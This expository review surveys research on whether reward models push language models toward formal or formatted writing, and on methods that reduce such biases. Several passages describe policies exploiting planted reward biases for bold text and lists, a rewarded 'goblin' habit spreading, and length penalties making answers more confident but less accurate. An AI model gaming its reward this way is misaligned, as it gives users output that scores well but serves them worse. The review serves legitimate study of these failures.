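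In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on bold text and lists rather than formality. They started with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and removed every comparison that contained the feature under study. They then added a few artificial comparisons between two versions of the same answer, one with bold text or a list and one without, and always labeled the version with the feature as better.

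After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in the feature:

| Artificial comparisons added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding 0.7% more data, at most about 500 comparisons, was enough to give the reward model a strong preference for bold or bulleted answers. So few comparisons had this effect partly because the formatted answer won every one. When answers with a feature always win, a larger reward gap always fits the data better, so training keeps widening the gap. The rest of the data couldn't counteract this, because Zhang and colleagues had removed every comparison in which a bold or bulleted answer lost. A mild human preference for formal wording, in data where formal answers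 often lose, would have less effect per comparison.

The researchers then trained language models against these reward models. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst of each five, and the researchers trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. They did this with each of four reward models, one of which was trained without artificial comparisons. All four resulting language models used more bold text and more lists than the original.

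Lists became more common after training against the reward model with nothing added, even though that reward model showed almost no preference for lists in matched pairs. Perhaps the better answers happened to contain more lists, or DPO had side effects. A feature can therefore become more common in training even if the reward model doesn't favor it for its own sake. Differences among the trained models are better evidence of the reward model's influence. The model trained against a reward model with a planted bias toward bold text used more bold than the model trained against one without that bias, and the planted comparisons were the intended difference between the two.

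Zhang and colleagues also compared training methods, starting from a version of Llama 3 with milder formatting habits. In ordinary DPO, all the answers come from the model as it was before training. In iterative DPO, the partly trained model writes new answers for the reward model to rank. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used bold text and lists about as often as after ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds increased this use. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also increased it more than ordinary DPO did, though with a weaker KL penalty (0.01 against 0.1). Best-of-n sampling also exploited the planted preferences.

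A bias toward formality would be harder to add to the data this cleanly, because bold text can be removed without changing any words, while making an answer casual means rewriting it. But the experiment does show, for one kind of style, that a small bias in the data produced a biased reward model, and that a language model trained against it learned the same bias.

### A reward for arguing well

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, looked at wording itself, but their reward came from the model's judgements of its own arguments, not from human raters. They wanted to improve the model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments.

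The training material was 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic solver had checked that, as encoded, no course of action could fulfill both conflicting duties. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, to make 780 prompts. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared the quality of the arguments in all 28 pairs of answers, in both orders. Answers that won more often got a higher reward, minus a penalty for being longer than the other seven.

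Training went through the prompts twice, so the researchers could compare the model's earlier and later answers to the same dilemma. They measured 101 features of language and layout and focused on those that changed in the same way in all three training runs. "Must", "should" and "thus" became more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Sentences became shorter and simpler in structure. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the result a prescriptive register, because the model had moved from weighing considerations to giving verdicts.

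To see whether reward explained these changes, the researchers checked which features were associated with higher reward among the eight answers to each prompt. Half of the features that had changed consistently were clearly associated with reward, and 82% of these had moved in the rewarded direction, compared with the roughly 50% expected if direction were unrelated to reward. The reward therefore clearly favored about 41% of all the consistent changes. Words of necessity, such as "must", were associated with the highest reward.

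Some of the remaining changes show how a style can spread without being rewarded. Bullet points became more common even though answers with more of them scored slightly lower. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, although the length penalty had offset the judge's tendency to score longer answers higher. The penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it could not prevent all eight from getting longer together. Longer answers also have room for more of other features. The use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, but by only 0.26 once the researchers controlled for length.

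The old novels were not the main source of the stiff, moralizing style. Training on invented dilemmas instead reproduced 69% of the clear changes, at nearly the same strength. The model's judgement did not improve along with its tone. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often when giving everyday advice.

This is good evidence that reward can select a whole style of writing, though a planted bias would give stronger evidence. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and none of the runs rewarded the opposite style. It is unclear whether the answers became more formal. "Thus" and "must" suggest formality, but short sentences with few subordinate clauses suggest the opposite, and nobody rated the answers for formality. On arguments written by people, the untrained judge agreed with human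 ratings in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a consistent verdict, but no one checked whether people would have liked the style it later rewarded.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that the company's models picked up in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The company explains that many small incentives shape a model's behavior. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

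According to the newsletter Generative AI for Curious People, OpenAI used outputs from this training to train the model further, and the rewarded habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then retired the personality and cleaned up the rewards and training data for its next model. In the meantime, it instructed its coding tool Codex never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

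Formal wording could spread in the same way. If a developer rewarded a measured, professional tone in answers about law or medicine, the tone might turn up in cooking tips too. OpenAI says that no failed test or jump in a training metric revealed the goblin habit, which grew gradually until it was hard to miss. Formality would be harder to notice, because readers notice a goblin in an answer about software, but few would remark on "prior to" where an earlier model wrote "before".

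The case is less useful as evidence about human raters. The reward was for a personality that OpenAI had designed, so we can't tell from it whether raters' tastes would have led to the same result. The case also concerns a few unusual words, which are easier to measure than formal prose and have fewer other explanations.

### Are newer chatbots more formal?

Findeis and colleagues compared ten newer chatbots with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their strength measure here is the share of prompts on which an AI judge found the newer model more formal, minus the share on which it found GPT-4o more formal. A value of −0.80 means the judge found the newer model less formal on at least 80% of the prompts.

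The comparison used two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column applies the same measure to length, and its values are positive for models that wrote longer answers than GPT-4o.

| Model | Formality, Gemini as judge | Formality, Claude as judge | Length, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | −0.06 | −0.26 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.39 | −0.67 | −0.85 |
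| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.80 | −0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.14 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.16 | −0.52 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.03 | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.59 |

With Claude as the judge, all ten models were less formal than GPT-4o. With Gemini as the judge, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were less formal, but two of Google's were about as formal and one was more formal. Bias toward their own companies' models doesn't seem to explain the judges' disagreement, because switching judges moved the figures for OpenAI's models by a similar amount. In a smaller test with a third judge, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.3-Chat was again clearly less formal than GPT-4o (−0.29), but Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not measurably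 different from it.

The result for GPT-5.3-Chat is therefore fairly solid, but the others depend on which judge is used. None of them suggests a general rise in formality since GPT-4o. The figures cover only each model's default personality, and models released since then may differ.

Length may account for much of the pattern. Across the ten models, the length and formality figures correlate at 0.92 with Gemini as the judge, and at 0.76 when both sets of figures come from Claude. The models with the shortest answers, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat, are also the least formal, though ten models from three companies are a small sample. A developer trying to shorten a model's answers could have made them less formal as a by-product.

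### Could less formal models be following their raters?

If raters prefer casual answers, a reward model trained on their choices should push the policy toward casual wording, so a fall in formality is consistent with the idea that models adopt whatever style earns reward. The best example is Llama 4 Maverick. Around the time Meta released it in April 2025, visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on a different, experimental version. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts as the experimental one and compared their answers.

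| The Arena version, compared with the public one | Strength |
|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.97 |
| Uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| Has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Uses more casual language | 0.83 |
| Uses more formal language | −0.37 |

Length can't explain the drop in formality this time, because the less formal version wrote the longer answers. The two versions are also closely related, so they are less likely to differ in their pretraining than two models from different companies. The drop also fits what is known about the site's voters. They tend to choose longer answers with more formatting, and Movva and colleagues found that they strongly favor an informal, expressive tone.

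But this doesn't show that votes, or a reward model trained on them, produced the style. Findeis and colleagues also found that Arena voters were almost neutral about formal language (0.03), so the argument depends on which study of voters' taste we trust. The voters' other preferences were mild too. They only slightly favored longer answers (0.16), yet the Arena version's answers were longer almost every time. Strong optimization can turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit, but an instruction to be chatty and thorough can produce the same habit. We can't tell from the comparison how Meta trained either version or what instructions they ran under.

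The size of the change in register is uncertain as well. The scores for "more casual" and "more formal" should be equal in size and opposite in sign, but they are 0.83 and −0.37. The AI judge may often have decided that formality didn't apply, or may have found some of the long answers both more casual and more formal.

OpenAI's models fit this explanation less well. In all three preference datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied, people favored longer answers and more structured formatting, but GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat moved sharply away from both. A reward based only on such preferences would have pushed the models toward longer, more structured answers. OpenAI may have used raters with different tastes, penalized length, or chosen a plainer style and trained for it. We don't know which, so we can't attribute the accompanying drop in formality to raters' preferences.

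### What happens when models edit human writing

GPT-4o may itself write more formally than most people do, so a model that is less formal than GPT-4o isn't necessarily casual. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used human writing as the starting point instead. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the revisions.

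The share of each word class typically changed by less than 5% when the students revised their own work. Language models making general improvements cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. GPT-5 mini also increased nouns by 27%. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. The essays lost much of their first-person voice and read more like academic prose.

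Using fewer pronouns and more nouns and adjectives raises Heylighen and Dewaele's F-score, but the models also removed determiners, a class that includes articles, which lowers it. The researchers did not calculate the score, but a second study of theirs allows a rough estimate. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, some with help from GPT-4o mini. Essays written largely by the model had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. If a person's essay contained 10% pronouns, 20% nouns and 6% adjectives, these changes would raise its F-score by about 5 points. In the Dutch data, novels and scientific texts differ by 13 points.

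People who relied heavily on the model said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without help. If raters reacted the same way, ratings of overall satisfaction would do little to discourage the change.

Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether reward caused any of this. They had no version of the models from before preference training, and an essay meant to suit a newspaper's opinion page may call for a fairly formal style anyway. Their results are compatible with the chatbot comparison, since a model can be less formal than GPT-4o in conversation and still more formal than a student.

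### Other reasons why models write formally

A model may learn formal prose long before reward training begins, because language models first learn to predict text from web pages, books and encyclopedias, much of it edited for publication. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in the words models use to express obligation. In stories, answers to questions and student essays, models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people do today. They used "must", "cannot" and other more formal or procedural words about as often as people, or more often. Their overall rate of obligation words was within the range found in published English books since 1920, while people writing informally online often exceeded that range.

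Hart and colleagues conclude that the models' usage reflects the formal writing they learned from. That is plausible, but later training could also explain the match with books, since all of these models were finished products. Developers may have trained them on example answers in a bookish style, or raters may have preferred that style. The results do suggest that the prescriptive register in the Gemma experiment is not typical of language models. Training in that experiment made "must" and "should" more common, while released models use "should" less than people do.

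The example answers used in instruction tuning are a second possible cause, because models tend to copy their register. Earlier research cited by Hart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models use unusually many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs), the same feature that made the formal pasta answer formal. But many of these models were trained on both example answers and preferences, so comparing them with an untuned model isn't enough to separate the two effects.

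Research on formatting gives slight evidence of a difference between fine-tuning on example answers and preference training. Zhang and colleagues chose a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had fine-tuned on example answers because it used much less bold text and far fewer lists than Meta's own chat version, which had also been through preference training. But the two versions were trained on different example answers, which could explain the gap, and the comparison concerns layout rather than formal wording.

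A prompt can change a model's style without any training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how often their model gave hedged, indirect replies to people asking for everyday advice. Training with the reward cut the share of such replies from 25.5% to 6.2%, while putting four suitable examples in the untrained model's prompt cut it to 0.1%. Someone who saw only the replies might have attributed the prompted model's style to a stronger reward.

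The setting that a prompt describes matters too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices in settings they treated as formal (a news article or school essay), in settings they treated as informal (a Reddit post or video script), and with no setting at all. They measured the models' preferences, not their wording, and found that the preferences often changed with the setting. Answers given with no setting followed their own pattern rather than falling in the middle. If register behaves similarly, a model's formality on questions with no setting may be a poor guide to how formally it writes an email or a forum post.

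Instructions and rewards are also hard to separate, because a developer can turn a style rule into a reward by asking raters or an AI judge to apply it. Deleting an instruction should remove a style that depends on it, but a style reinforced by training can persist, as the goblins did outside the Nerdy setting.

Several of these causes can operate at once. Pretraining could give a model the habit of writing formally, and reward could then strengthen or weaken that habit. A chatbot may therefore write formally even though its reward slightly discouraged formality, or casually even though its reward slightly favored it.

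## What reduces a reward model's preference for formality?

Developers can counter a formality bonus when raters compare answers, while the reward model trains on those comparisons, after it is trained, or when people evaluate the finished chatbot. Researchers have tested fixes at each stage, mostly for biases toward length and formatting, with a few tests on jargon and politeness. The right fix for formality depends partly on whether the bonus comes from the raters' taste or arises because the reward model measures quality poorly.

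### Instructing the raters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters four criteria in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. The guidelines told raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact, to penalize needless length, and to pick the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. The guidelines did not mention formality, but they allowed raters to favor it by asking them to prefer answers that were "generally better written".

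Raters also had to explain their choices in writing. A language model checked these explanations for ten aspects of style, including friendliness, politeness, humor and authority, and found at least one in 5.9% of the explanations. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance.

The evidence that guidance reduces raters' preference for formality is weak. Formality wasn't one of the ten aspects the researchers counted in raters' explanations. The closest, politeness and authority, came up in only 0.6% and 0.3% of explanations, but 38.0% discussed how well written an answer was. The researchers counted that separately from style, and a rater who liked formal wording might well have described it that way. Raters' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. They knew which criteria ranked highest, so someone swayed by a formal tone had an incentive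 to write about correctness. And since every rater got the guidance, nobody knows what they would have written without it. A better test would give the guidance to half the raters, show everyone pairs that differ only in formality, and compare their choices.

Raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, which may be more useful against a formality bonus. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and personal preference, so a choice based on tone should get that rating. In one version of training, the researchers multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

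Suppose that in half the comparisons raters have only a slight preference and favor the formal answer 60% of the time, and that in the other half one answer is much better and formality makes no difference. If formality were the reward model's only input, it would score formal answers 0.20 higher than informal ones when all comparisons had equal weight, but only 0.10 higher under a loss that gives more weight to stronger preferences. Weighting raised the score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7. The researchers did not test whether it reduced any bias in style.

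### Hiding register from the raters

A more direct approach is to have a language model rewrite both answers in the same neutral register before raters see them. The rewrites would have to preserve mistakes as well as facts, because raters can't penalize an error that has been corrected.

The developer can then train on the original answers, labeled with the raters' choices, or on the rewrites. Using the originals keeps the raters' taste for formality out of the data, but a model that judges quality imprecisely can still learn a bonus for formality if formal answers are better on average. With the rewrites, register never differs within a pair, so the model can't learn or unlearn a formality bonus from them. Any association between formality and quality that the underlying language model already had could therefore survive.

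Some evidence that matching the style of answers helps comes from reward models rather than raters. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The models picked the right answer 74% of the time when both answers had the same length and layout, but only 46% of the time when the wrong one was more elaborate. Raters may be less easily misled than reward models, and formal wording may matter less than layout.

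### Adding altered answers to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues searched Skywork, the preference data their four reward models had been trained on, for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the researchers paired this rewrite with the chosen answer, which remained the winner. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from the old, then trained the reward models further on the mixture.

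The table shows how often the reward models then disagreed with the majority of raters on pairs that differed in one feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Flattery | up 3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure, mainly lists | up 4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The method did worst on lists and flattery. The reward models hadn't favored these features more than people did, so training them to penalize the features moved them further from the raters' preferences.

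The result for jargon is the most relevant to formality, but a simple rule would have done better. Disagreement with the raters was above 50% before the intervention and still above 33% afterwards. Always picking the plain version would have disagreed with them only 20.9% of the time.

To apply the method to formality, a developer would rewrite rejected answers in formal language. Adding too many of these rewrites would create a bias against formality. If the formal answer wins 544 of 1,000 comparisons in which only one answer is formal, and all other differences are ignored, the reward gap is 0.18. Adding 88 comparisons that the formal answer loses reduces the gap to zero, but adding 200 brings it to −0.19, which is about as large as the original bias.

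In practice each new comparison has less influence than this, because the rejected answer was usually worse to begin with. If the model already scores it two points below the chosen answer, a formality bonus of 0.18 raises the loss only from 0.13 to 0.15, so training on the pair changes the model little. Rewrites of answers that nearly won would have more effect.

A variant called tie training is less likely to overshoot. The developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature and labels them as ties. A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so its loss is lowest when the reward gap is zero. Adding 1,000 ties to the same 1,000 comparisons cuts the gap from 0.18 to 0.09, and more ties bring it closer to zero without making it negative. Moya and colleagues prove that, in their simplified linear model, tie training reduces reliance on spurious features without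 harming what the model learns about relevant ones.

Both methods can go wrong when the user wants formality, as in a tenant's letter to a landlord. Rewriting rejected letters formally and labeling them as losers would teach the model to penalize the formal wording the tenant needs, and labeling formal and casual versions as ties would teach it that formality doesn't matter. A developer could avoid this by adding ties for cooking tips and, for letters, comparisons in which a casual rewrite loses. Someone would first have to sort the prompts by how formal the response should be.

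### Changing how much each comparison counts

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*) kept the existing comparisons and changed their weights. They first trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of the model and measured how well each copy did on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the copies that fit a certain pair better also do better on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, then giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy there. The estimated effect is called a susceptibility:

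susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers specified the change they wanted, mainly a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower one on the hard ones. They solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

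Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. Roughly this pattern should appear when a model stops relying on style, since style had been helping it on the easy comparisons. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the accuracy test, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

The reweighting also lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons for RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently in part because the longer answer won. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A more detailed target, with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt, nearly eliminated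 the drop, but the gain on hard comparisons shrank to 10.2 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3.

For formality, the developer would need a benchmark in which the right answer is sometimes the more formal one and sometimes the more casual one. Separate goals for different requests could then preserve the reward for formality in formal letters while removing it from cooking tips. But the benchmark would have to keep length constant. RM-Bench varies both length and layout, and among training pairs of similar length, the new weights had almost no relation to lists or headings, so the method had mainly corrected for length. If the formal answers in a formality benchmark were longer, the method could again correct mainly for length.

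Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The resulting weights can be reused, at least within one family of models. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

### Keeping style out of the score during training

Earlier methods changed the reward model's design or training procedure. ODIN splits the scoring layer into one part for quality and another for length. The same design could include a part for formality, but only if the developer thinks of it beforehand. RRM trains the model to ignore properties that make responses preferred regardless of the prompt. If formality is favored uniformly across prompts, RRM might reduce that preference without anyone having to identify it.

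Yang and colleagues also try to reduce bias without specifying which bias to remove. Their reward model divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only the first. A second scoring layer is trained to predict the raters' choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. This is meant to leave only irrelevant properties in the second part. A penalty on the amount of information in the first part discourages the model from keeping properties there that don't help predict the raters' choices. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

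This approach may fail to remove a formality bonus, because the training favors properties that predict the raters' choices, and the bonus arises because formality predicts them. The penalty on information may push formality out of the score if it is a weak predictor, but if it is a strong one, the model is likely to treat it as relevant whether or not it improves an answer.

### Subtracting the bias from the score

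The simplest way to correct a trained reward model is to subtract a correction from its scores. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried two existing versions of this approach on length bias before testing their own method. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other estimates how scores rise with length across many answers and subtracts the whole trend.

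On the reward model FsfairX, the fixed penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 49.8% to 59.6% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 82.4%. Subtracting the trend overcorrected, with accuracy rising to 80.1% on the hard comparisons and falling to 59.6% on the easy ones, so the model now did better when the right answer was the plainer one.

A developer could fit scores against a measure of formality in the same way, but the trend would include any real difference in quality between formal and informal answers. If careful answers tend to be more formal, subtracting the trend would remove some of the reward for being careful.

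### Suppressing features inside the model

Sun and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity while it processes an answer. They use sparse autoencoders, the same kind of network Movva and colleagues used to look for raters' preferences. Other researchers had already trained these autoencoders on the underlying language model, with 131,072 possible features for each layer.

To find the features that respond to formatting, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, then remove the formatting without changing a word. They picked the top ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets these ten features to zero, converts the rest back into the model's internal values, and lets the model finish scoring.

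On average across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 points on easy ones. When the two answers had the same style, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly, without the autoencoder, lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, apparently because it also removed information about content.

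They also ran a small test on politeness, which is closer to formality. They took 200 mathematics and coding problems, each with a right and a wrong answer in plain text, and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. One reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a loss of nine answers. After the researchers suppressed the features associated with politeness, accuracy rose to 66.0%, a gain of ten. The researchers do not report how the edited model did on the original answers, so part of the recovery could come from a general change in its scores.

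Formality would probably be harder to suppress than Markdown or a stock phrase. Bold text has visible markers, and most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Changing "stir often" to "frequent stirring" involves grammar, which the model may represent in later layers. The autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activity well only in its first ten layers, so they might not capture a formality feature in a later layer.

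Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons instead. They chose five properties of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, use of bold text, and overlap with the words of the question. On 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each property. When the model scored a new answer, they fixed each of these neurons at its median activity, so that it no longer varied with the answer. This changed 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

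The effects were small. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. A developer could extend the method to formality by using a formality classifier to look for the relevant neurons. Formal answers tend to be longer, so many of those neurons might respond to length instead. To separate the two, the examples should include short formal answers and long casual ones.

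### Editing only the scoring layer

*BiasReducer*, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, leaves the model's internal activity alone and changes the last step, in which a set of weights w turns the representation of an answer into a score. For each property on a prepared list, such as length, confidence or flattery, it finds the direction C in which the representation moves when the property increases. It then reduces the weight that the score gives to that direction:

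new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Here w·C and C·C are dot products, and λ sets the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, movement along C no longer affects the score.

Suppose the score has a weight of 0.6 on a formality direction and 0.8 on a direction that represents precise detail. A formal rewrite that moves an answer 0.3 units along the formality direction raises its score by 0.18. An edit that removes half of the formality weight (λ = 0.5) cuts this gain to 0.09, and one that removes all of it (λ = 1) eliminates the gain. But if adding dates and names to a letter moves it 0.2 units along the formality direction and 0.5 along the detail direction, the full edit also cuts the reward for those additions from 0.52 to 0.40.

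The method chooses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set limit. That limit could prevent a full correction for formality. In the earlier example of unbiased raters and a noisy model, ignoring formality lowered accuracy by two points, so a one-point limit would rule out a full correction.

For each new dataset, *BiasReducer* ranks the properties by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits. It works without data on which answers people preferred. On average over five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 18.0 on Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Further training with a method based on RRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons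 by 4.2 points.

Choosing edits without using human preferences can remove useful properties. In a collection of legal letters, for example, scores might depend heavily on formality because formal letters are better. The ranking would then put formality near the top of the properties to remove.

### Adjusting the evaluation

Statistical style control leaves the reward model as it is and corrects the ranking of finished chatbots. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength. Style control, which the site introduced in 2024, adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

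P(voter chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + c·d))

The number d is the difference in style, and c, which is fitted to all the votes, measures how much that difference sways voters. The original version controlled for length and for Markdown headings, bold text and lists, but not for formality.

A formality term would be easy to add if someone measured the formality of every answer. Suppose a chatbot that always answers formally wins 55% of its contests against one that always answers casually, an advantage of 0.20 in log-odds. If formal wording accounts for 0.18 of that, based on votes across the whole site, the advantage shrinks to 0.02 and the adjusted win rate is about 51%. The correction would be smaller on the real site, where Findeis and colleagues found that voters were almost neutral about formality. It could also underrate a formal chatbot whose answers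 are better for reasons that the other terms don't capture.

Style control affects training only indirectly. It can keep an inflated ranking from leading developers to choose a more formal version of a chatbot, but a reward model trained on the same votes would still learn any bonus for formality they contain.

### Comparing the repairs

RM-Bench allows a rough comparison of several methods, since a smaller gap between easy and hard comparisons means less reliance on style.

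| Repair | Reward model | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by susceptibilities | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Suppressing autoencoder features | Average of six | 88.1% → 83.0% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| Neuron intervention | GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| Neuron intervention | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |

Reweighting closed most of the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons, but Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench itself. Sun and colleagues used separate examples to find the features they suppressed, so their smaller improvement is better evidence of what would happen on new data.

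The methods also differ in what they require and in what they do to formal answers that users want.

| Repair | Must the developer name the bias? | If the user wants formality | Policy trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | Yes | Penalizes it, unless the added pairs vary by request | None reported |
| Reweighting by susceptibilities | No, but a benchmark must expose it | Separate goals can protect it | None reported |
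| Factored representation | No | Keeps it if it predicts raters' choices well | Yes, with PPO |
| Suppressing autoencoder features | Yes, through matched examples | Ignores it | None reported |
| Neuron intervention | Yes, as something measurable | Ignores it | Yes, with DPO |
| *BiasReducer* | It must be on the list | May remove it for the whole dataset | Yes, with GRPO |

The first column is less of an obstacle for formality than for unnoticed biases, because formality already has a name and several imperfect measures. The second column is harder to deal with, because methods that act on a trained model mostly make it less sensitive to register, whatever the request. Of the methods here, only those that change the training data let the developer directly teach the model when formality is suitable.

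Training a policy with an edited reward model can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Shinoda and colleagues used their edited reward models to rank answers to about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the rankings. With both reward models, the edit raised both policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. But the style of the answers hardly changed. Training Gemma with the original GRM made its answers 16% longer, and training it with the edited GRM made them 14% longer. With FsfairX, the edit had almost no effect on length, so the higher win rates may have little to do with less biased style.

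Liu and colleagues found clearer effects on behavior. Policies trained with their edited reward model were less wordy and flattered users less, and an AI judge rated their quality about the same.

Partly reducing the bias may not be enough, because training can amplify what remains. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, halving the reward gap of 0.18 would still raise the share of formal answers from 30% to 51%. Adding too many rejected formal answers to the training data, which overcorrected the gap to −0.19, would cut that share to 6%, including for people who asked for a formal letter.

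## Does removing one bias push a policy towards another?

Removing one bias can push a policy towards another. In the clearest experiment so far, a penalty on length made a policy's answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They did not measure formality, but correcting a formality bias could have the same effect.

Removing one bias can push a policy towards another because unwanted features are correlated. A language model that is unsure of a fact may add qualifications and background, so its short answers are often its confident ones. A penalty on length then favors confident answers, which reward models already tend to score higher. The high-scoring answers are now both short and confident, so training the policy to write shorter answers also pushes it towards confident ones.

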